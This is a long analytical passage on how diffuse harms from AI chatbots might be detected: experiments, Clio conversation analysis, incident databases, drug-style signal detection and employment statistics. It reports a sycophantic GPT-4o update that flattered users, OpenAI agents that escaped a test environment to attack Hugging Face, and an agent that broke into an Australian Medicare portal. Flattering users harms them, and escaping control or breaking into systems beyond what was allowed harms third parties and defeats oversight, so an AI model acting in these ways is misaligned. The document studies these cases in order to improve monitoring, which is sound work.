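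Economists used this design before generative AI existed. In 235 areas of France, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young graduates who were offered help finding a job. Graduates assigned to the programme found stable jobs faster than those who were not, but partly at the others' expense, and the programme appeared to bring very little net benefit.

These designs need far more people, because residents of one town share an economy, schools and local news. If each town has m participants and any two participants' outcomes have correlation ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This follows from the formula for correlated errors, with residents in place of decision-makers. With 10,000 participants per town and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is 11. Detecting the rise in medicine mistakes from 1% to 1.02% would then take 88 million people in 8,800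 towns instead of eight million. Group designs are therefore practical for detecting large effects on a class or a local market, but hardly practical for detecting very diffuse harm.

The groups must also be separate. If applicants with the tool take jobs in neighbouring towns without it, the success rate rises in their own towns and falls in the neighbouring ones, and the experiment again exaggerates the benefit. Online markets are especially hard to divide, since buyers and sellers may come from anywhere.

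Finding a group that does not use AI is harder still. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at a billion by 2026, and Doshi and Hauser had to exclude three people in their unaided group who admitted using AI. Researchers can no longer withhold chatbots from a whole town, but they can still randomise access to anything not yet in general use. For example, a developer could release a new feature in some randomly chosen towns months before others.

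## Conversation records held by AI companies

Developers store users' conversations, so they can study how people use chatbots without recruiting participants. These records are far larger than any experiment, and they show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. But no team could read millions of messages a day, many of the messages are private, and the records don't show what people did after a conversation.

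### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having employees read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads a sample of conversations and summarises features of each, such as the language and what the user wants, leaving out private details. Software then converts the summaries into numbers and groups those with similar meanings by k-means clustering. This method starts with a set number of centre points, then repeatedly assigns each summary to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group.

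Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private details. A model then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to people writing a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

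In an accuracy test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. The conversations covered 20 known topics in 15 languages. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%, perhaps partly because Claude tended not to write realistic examples. In a privacy test, an AI auditor rated data from 5,000 real conversations at each stage of processing. It found details that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

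### Patterns that nobody had searched for

Because Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, it can reveal problems that the designers of a specific test, such as whether a model will help to make a weapon, did not think of. In one large group, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam. Clio also led them to accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to obtain explicit role-play, and to others that resold access to Claude.

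For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The published privacy results therefore do not apply to these investigations.

Open-ended search can also expose gaps in tests for known problems. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how worrying they were, then compared the scores with the warnings from Anthropic's automatic filters. The filters often flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless requests for help with a CV. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

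The abuse that Clio uncovered came from accounts doing unusual things in similar ways, which made them stand out as a group. A diffuse harm may not form such a group. If Claude became slightly more flattering in every conversation, Clio would still sort the conversations into the same topics, and an analyst looking at those topics would see nothing new. Clio could measure flattery, but only if an analyst had already thought to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio overlooks rare events and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

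### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's checks failed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

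Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which put prepared questions to the model, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that informed the release decision measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk and some were researching related problems. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly mentioned. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the tests and the user trial than to the expert testers' impressions, and released the update.

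A larger user trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI was measuring approval, and the randomised experiments found that people tend to approve of flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user, who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and got a reply that celebrated hunger. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

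The problem came to light within days because it was sudden and visible in the answers. Users might not have noticed the same change if OpenAI had spread it over 20 small updates. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March the company's leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update cannot have caused these earlier signs of trouble, because it did not yet exist.

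In the same month, OpenAI and MIT published a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

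After the April failure, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. The new tests should catch another flattering model, but the commitment matters more for problems that nobody has named yet, because testers may sense that something is wrong before anyone knows what to measure.

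### Signs of lost judgement in Claude conversations

A company can search its records for a problem once somebody has named it. Sharma and colleagues used Clio this way to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for possible distortion of the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions.

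Only 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, but the risks were concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who ask for personal advice.

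Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, beyond the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report what went wrong. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs, but below-average ratings to those they regretted. Complaints and ratings can reveal harms that users notice, but may miss false beliefs because the people who hold them think they are true.

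Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could trace the rise in moderate and severe cases only in conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer. In their sample of more than 500,000, the rise was sharpest around June 2025. It also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot be the whole explanation. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Deleting old conversations protects privacy but removes the baseline needed to detect slow changes. A company could delete the text and keep counts if it knew in advance what to count.

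The ratings are rough. The model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so random ratings would do so about 63% of the time if all levels were equally common. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture and should not be read as precise estimates.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

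The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any week even without ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who do not use the chatbot. The weekly figures also cannot be added up to get a yearly total, because the 1.2 million may be largely the same people each week or mostly different ones.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are suicidal, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, for a total more than seven times the true number. If the false-alarm rate then rises from 1% to 1.1%, the detector will flag about 1,000 more people, as it would if the number of suicidal users grew by 74%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change its results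 considerably, and that future figures may not be comparable with these.

The estimates are still useful. OpenAI learned from them roughly how many people its safeguards had to serve, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimates that an update then cut undesirable responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but it defined "undesirable" itself. Outside clinicians who judged responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

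### What one company's records leave out

An employer that screens applicants with Claude would normally connect its own software to the model instead of typing into the chatbot. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude this kind of use, as well as use by Team and Enterprise customers. The company runs Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations, but only authorised staff see the results. Public findings from Clio therefore provide almost no information about monoculture in hiring or lending, where the harm would come mainly from organisations.

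Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI now releases regular figures, called Signals, on how ChatGPT use varies by region, age group and task. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports by two AI companies do not mention erotic content, although Clio had found networks of accounts seeking it. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel criticises company reports more broadly: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

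Detecting harm can conflict with privacy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and concluded that they train models on users' conversations unless they explicitly say otherwise. It also warns that people may give a chatbot sensitive facts with more context than they would reveal elsewhere. Keeping conversations for years would help researchers study harms that develop slowly, but would also make a leak or misuse of the records more damaging.

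### Data from outside the companies

Some researchers collect conversations without the companies' help. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained their chat histories under EU data protection law and donated them. Their conversations averaged six turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other datasets. Studies based on those two datasets may therefore miss much of the long, involved use where dependence could develop. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Software on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload.

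Donated histories can show how one person's use changes over months, which Clio's separate samples cannot. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that clinicians need this kind of record. *Beyond Red Teaming*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, acknowledges that people who donate may be unusual. Small samples can also miss rare problems. If 0.15% of users show a sign of distress, a sample of 300 will contain fewer than one such person on average.

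Larger public collections have other biases. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations with five companies' chatbots, taken from links that users had made public, and people probably do not publish their most private exchanges. The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, combined seven datasets into 24,521 conversations with 52 models. Both can help check whether a pattern at one company also occurs elsewhere, but the AI Observatory's collection would contain only about 19 cases of a problem as rare as severe belief distortion was in Claude's records.

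*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another approach, a pilot that year in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, but were free to publish unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. Anthropic says its partners pursued questions it would not have thought of, which is a good reason to let outsiders search for unseen risks.

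The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Results also depended heavily on how researchers worded their questions, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check the answers. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing is wrong. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groups. It also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the other groups in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how users had evaded its safeguards.

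Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. However, they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in response. That will protect users better, but the tool will discard more small patterns that might be early signs of a new harm.

### Pooling statistics across companies

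*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments help connect information about how people use AI after its release. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US digital rights group CDT, asks companies to publish summary statistics for sensitive areas such as health care and education, and to make it easy for users to donate their conversation histories.

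Companies would first have to count the same things. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three of them classified conversations by work task. Anthropic used Claude and its own hierarchy of tasks. Microsoft and OpenAI both used a standard list of work activities, but they assigned conversations to it with different models and reported the results at different levels of detail. Differences between companies' figures may therefore come from their methods rather than their users. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations so that other developers could apply them, which would remove part of this problem.

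Adding up companies' final statistics can also hide a pattern that spans several companies. Suppose five companies each drop any group with fewer than 100 accounts, and a new kind of harm affects 60 accounts at each company. All five would discard their group, although the combined 300 accounts would pass the threshold. To find the harm, the companies would have to combine their summaries before applying the threshold, and those summaries contain more private information than the final statistics.

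Companies' user counts also cannot be added together to get a total, because some people use several chatbots. If two companies each report a million users in distress, the total could be between one and two million. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026) uses web traffic data to avoid double counting visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but such data do not show what people discuss.

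Companies also have commercial reasons to resist. CDT observes that they withhold usage data partly to keep competitors from exploiting it, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that publishing even Claude's most common uses could hurt Anthropic commercially. If only one company reports a million distressed users, it may also look worse than a rival that never counted. Requiring all companies to report would reduce this disadvantage. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) favours legislation to close the information gap, noting that voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed and that a lack of public data delayed action.

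The EU can already require some access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, after OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months to comply with additional duties, including giving vetted researchers access to data for qualifying research on systemic risks (Search Engine Journal, 2026). ChatGPT is the first chatbot with this status (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026), so researchers who want to compare it with its competitors will still depend on what the other companies choose to share.

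## Incident reports

A developer can search its own records, but it has little reason to publish what it finds. Incident reports can also come from victims, journalists, researchers and anyone else who notices that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The idea comes from aviation, where airlines share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid the same mistakes.

### Who reports and what counts

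The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone. Most are links to news articles. Editors check that a report describes an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system, then group all reports of the same event under one number. An allegation is enough, so an entry does not prove that AI caused the harm.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans world news automatically and uses language models to select and group the relevant articles. An incident can be a single event or a series, and AI may have contributed to the harm only indirectly. The monitor also records hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm, so it could include Irregular's password research once the press had covered it. Because the monitor relies on news coverage, a rise in entries may reflect more harm or more press interest in AI.

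Some laws require companies to report incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner if someone has died. This duty will have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The rules will apply later still, from August 2028, to systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the European Commission that they had set up a contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

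Developers of the most capable models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to fine them if they do not. The Office has also opened a complaints channel for the public, but people can use it only to report suspected breaches of the Act, not harms that arise while every company obeys the law.

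California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
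- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A single incident is "catastrophic" if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a billion people lost $100 each, the total would be a hundred times the financial threshold, but it would not count unless one incident caused all the losses.

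### Harms that never become incidents

These collections generally include a harm only if it is a distinct event with a known victim and a plausible link to AI, and if someone has a reason to report it. The extra medicine mistakes in the earlier example would meet almost none of these conditions. Of the 10.2 million people in a billion who would make the mistake, 10 million would have made it without the chatbot, so a doctor who blamed something else would be right 50 times out of 51. Neither the doctor nor the patient could tell which mistakes the chatbot caused, so nobody would report them.

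Gradual harms, such as junior staff slowly losing the chance to learn their trade, are hard to report as incidents because they don't happen on a particular date. An applicant also can't report that ten employers rejected her using the same screening model, because she and the employers may not know that they share it.

A public body that set its priorities by counting entries would therefore spend its money on sudden and visible harms. The OECD's hazard category helps a little, because researchers can describe a danger before it harms anyone, but only if someone has already studied it.

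### Three months to report a break-in

The events at OpenAI in 2026 should have been easy to report, since they were distinct, had identifiable victims and left records on the company's computers. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

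OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found more cases, including one in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, so it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

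| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, nine days after the email | 92 |

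Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the break-in and its handling of the response. It had told Services Australia that it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

A deadline of 15 days from discovery, like the one in California's SB 53, would have brought the email forward by about two weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but had not looked for it. SB 53 itself would probably not have covered the breach, because nobody was hurt. Reporting laws also depend on developers detecting incidents through monitoring, and a diffuse harm may leave no entry in a developer's logs.

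The public also depends on the company to learn how many incidents there have been. In September, OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, bringing the total to 19. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of them all. If those cases include the 19 published incidents, the public has seen fewer than a quarter of them, though the two counts may use different definitions.

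These are allegations in a lawsuit. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its old records and publishing cases that outsiders might never have found. But the complaint cites incidents revealed this way, which gives other developers a reason not to search their own records.

### Did hurried repairs cause the November outages?

In November 2026, several large American systems failed within five days. Microsoft's email and messaging services went down for hours on Thursday 12 November. On Friday, a failure in the air traffic control system grounded all US flights for several hours. On Monday, a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, delayed transactions across the financial system (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*).

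A common explanation for the outages is that AI tools had found so many security flaws that organisations were rushing out repairs, known as patches, and some patches broke the systems they were meant to protect. If this is right, the outages are a systemic harm that many organisations produced while each acted sensibly. The evidence for this explanation varies considerably in quality.

The most dramatic version came from the *Washington Sun*, which reported that bank chief executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), traces the story to three anonymous sources and rates it misleading because official explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the aviation regulator contradict it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) does report a statement from a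 spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linking botched patches to the bank outages and to one at the NSA. That statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous source, but it is still second-hand.

*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, was more careful. Citing security experts and officials, it said the causes were unclear but patching was "likely a major factor". Many of the experts quoted in the press run companies that sell security or IT services. The director of national intelligence told Congress there was no indication that the outages were related.

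The best evidence came on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed recent banking glitches to real-time patching in response to AI (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He should know what happened at his own bank, although this explanation also makes the bank look diligent. JPMorgan had blamed an isolated software bug, which a bad patch could have introduced, but it did not mention a patch. Microsoft said that its failure arose during an upgrade, which need not have been a security patch. Hurried patches therefore probably caused some of the banks' trouble, but their role in the other failures is unproven. A technical account of which change broke which system would settle the matter.

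The mechanism itself is plausible. The Straits Times, citing the security firm Qualys, reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. If each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one failure rises from about 6% with 60 fixes to about 70% with 1,200, even when engineers test each fix as carefully as before. In practice they test less, because attackers can also use AI to exploit a flaw once it is public.

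A bank that delays a patch bears most of the risk of a break-in itself, but if it rushes the patch and its systems fail, other banks' customers suffer too. JPMorgan's spokesperson described such a spillover, saying that other banks slowed only in their dealings with JPMorgan. Each bank therefore has some reason to patch faster than is best for all of them together.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disputes that this is a failure. He told Forlini that it is like closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse, and he expects the number of repairs to fall once the worst flaws are gone. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or 1.4%, so banks could delay many repairs at little risk if they knew which ones. But nobody can count the break-ins that the hurried repairs prevented, so Steinhauer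 may be right.

Incident collections are poorly suited to such a case. Each organisation would record a software fault of its own, and the AI tool that found the flaws worked as intended. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must start with an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible, so an outage that ends the same evening would not qualify. A source told Reuters that the American bank regulator contacted several lenders afterwards. A body that can question all the banks has a much better chance of finding a common cause.

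### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms that are too rare for any one hospital to recognise. Suppose a medicine injures one patient in 10,000. A hospital that gives it to 500 people a year will see about one case every 20 years and will probably dismiss it. If two million people take the medicine nationwide, 200 will be injured, and the regulator will receive ten reports even if doctors report only 5% of cases. Doctors can report a case on suspicion alone, without proving that the medicine caused the injury.

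The regulator then needs to know whether ten is a lot. One standard tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a problem appears in reports on one product with how often it appears in reports on all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here, a is the number of reports on the product that mention the problem, and b is the number that do not. The same counts for all other products are c and d. For example, suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports on one chatbot mention dependence, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports on all other AI systems. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4.

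Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, suggested treating a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a chi-squared test gives at least 4. The chatbot easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 65. The three researchers applied the criteria to 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew, which suggests that the method finds real problems. Another 17% needed further investigation.

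### What this would take for AI

Regulators could not simply run this calculation on today's AI incident collections. Drug regulators classify reactions with a shared dictionary. If one AI database records "dependence", another "overreliance" and a third "addiction", the 40 reports may never be grouped together. Each report would also have to name the underlying model and its version. If 50 apps run on one model and each receives two complaints, no app looks unusual, although the model is linked to 100 complaints. Model developers know which apps use their models, but the person who complains usually doesn't know which model an app runs on.

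The ratio also doesn't account for exposure, meaning how many people use each system and how much, so a high ratio can go with a low risk. If the chatbot has 100 million users and all the other systems together also have 100 million, its users report dependence at a rate of 0.4 per million, compared with 1 per million elsewhere. Its ratio is still 4 because its users report so few problems of other kinds. Developers would have to share usage figures before anyone could tell a dangerous product from one with few other faults.

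Harms from monoculture are harder to detect because the method compares products with each other. It can find a chatbot that is worse than the rest, but not a harm that all chatbots cause equally. If dependence made up 4% of the reports on each chatbot, every ratio would be 1. An investigator could compare chatbots with video games or social media instead, if people reported problems with those in the same way.

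Publicity can create a signal without any new harm. Suppose 10 of the chatbot's 1,000 reports mention dependence, giving a ratio of 1. A newspaper then runs a story about a user who became dependent on it, and 31 readers who had already had the same experience report it. Now 41 of 1,031 reports mention dependence, and the ratio is 4.

The same wave of reports can hide other problems. If a famous lawsuit prompts 1,000 more reports of dependence and this doubles the total, the share of every other complaint halves. A real problem with a ratio of 3 would drop to 1.5, below the usual threshold. Analysts can guard against both errors by repeating the calculation with only the reports that arrived before the story, or by leaving out dependence when looking for other problems. They would still miss people who don't think anything is wrong, such as users who rate a flattering chatbot highly and so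 are unlikely to report it. With drugs, a doctor may notice a problem that the patient does not, but most chatbot users have nobody in that position.

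## Public statistics and published text

Incident reports depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. Statistical offices and payroll companies count people whether or not anyone complains, and journals and code platforms keep dated copies of what people produce. Researchers who add up these records can find changes too small for any one person or company to notice. They then have to work out the causes, which is usually harder.

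### Jobs that nobody lost

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The report extended that trend and arrived at about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). It says the missing workers have not been laid off but are "not being hired in the first place."

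On average, a firm that would have had 22 office workers therefore has 21. Its manager may have decided not to replace someone who left, which leaves no redundancy for statisticians to count. The person who would have got the job never learns that it might have existed, so nobody complains.

The figure depends heavily on the trend line. The whole gap would disappear if white-collar job growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower after 2019 anyway, for example because more people were retiring. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. That was only five months after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for AI to have replaced many office workers, so something else probably started the decline.

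The report's figures on job adverts are better evidence about AI because they compare industries that use AI widely with the broader economy. In those industries, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, as estimated with GPT-4.

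Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. These totals give little sign of the decline among young workers in exposed jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

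The gap came from hiring. Firms did not dismiss young people in exposed jobs more often than before, and the rate at which these workers left their jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations.

Interest rates are another possible explanation, because they started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using earlier estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Builders, for example, are highly sensitive to them but have little exposure to AI. Young people's employment in the group most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 after adjusting for interest rates. However, the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected industries producing goods, so they may understate the effect on office work.

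To test whether earlier over-hiring explained the gap, the researchers removed technology firms and computer occupations, which had hired heavily in the pandemic. The gap remained. In firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and this gain had gone by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their over-hiring, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

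Education is a harder problem. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points and was only weakly significant. In their larger sample of firms, it shrank to about 6 points and was no longer significant. These data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have harmed young graduates, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

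The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points, and possibly zero, in a national census survey. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services but differed most for education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Some young people may also have found work at small firms that do not use ADP.

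### Studies that find little effect

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied American unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. They found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. They still found no significant rise when they also counted people who want a job but are not looking for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate.

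This is compatible with the payroll evidence. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant but works in a café counts as employed, so a shift from exposed to unexposed occupations need not raise unemployment. In the ADP sample, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

Norway's records cover every private-sector job, so there is no risk of an unrepresentative sample. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (2026) reports that employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations between October 2022 and February 2026, compared with 0.3% in the least exposed. These figures show little sign of a large AI effect on exposed occupations as a whole in Norway.

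The Danish research instead compares how people and firms fared depending on whether they adopted chatbots. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountancy, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Comparing changes since ChatGPT's release, they ruled out average effects larger than 2% on either pay or hours. Even daily chatbot use did not change workers' earnings.

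Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young people in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their hiring of young people more than other workplaces. Comparing employers within the same exposed occupations controls fairly well for interest rates and over-hiring, as long as both kinds of employer faced similar conditions. The result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy a chatbot and stop hiring juniors.

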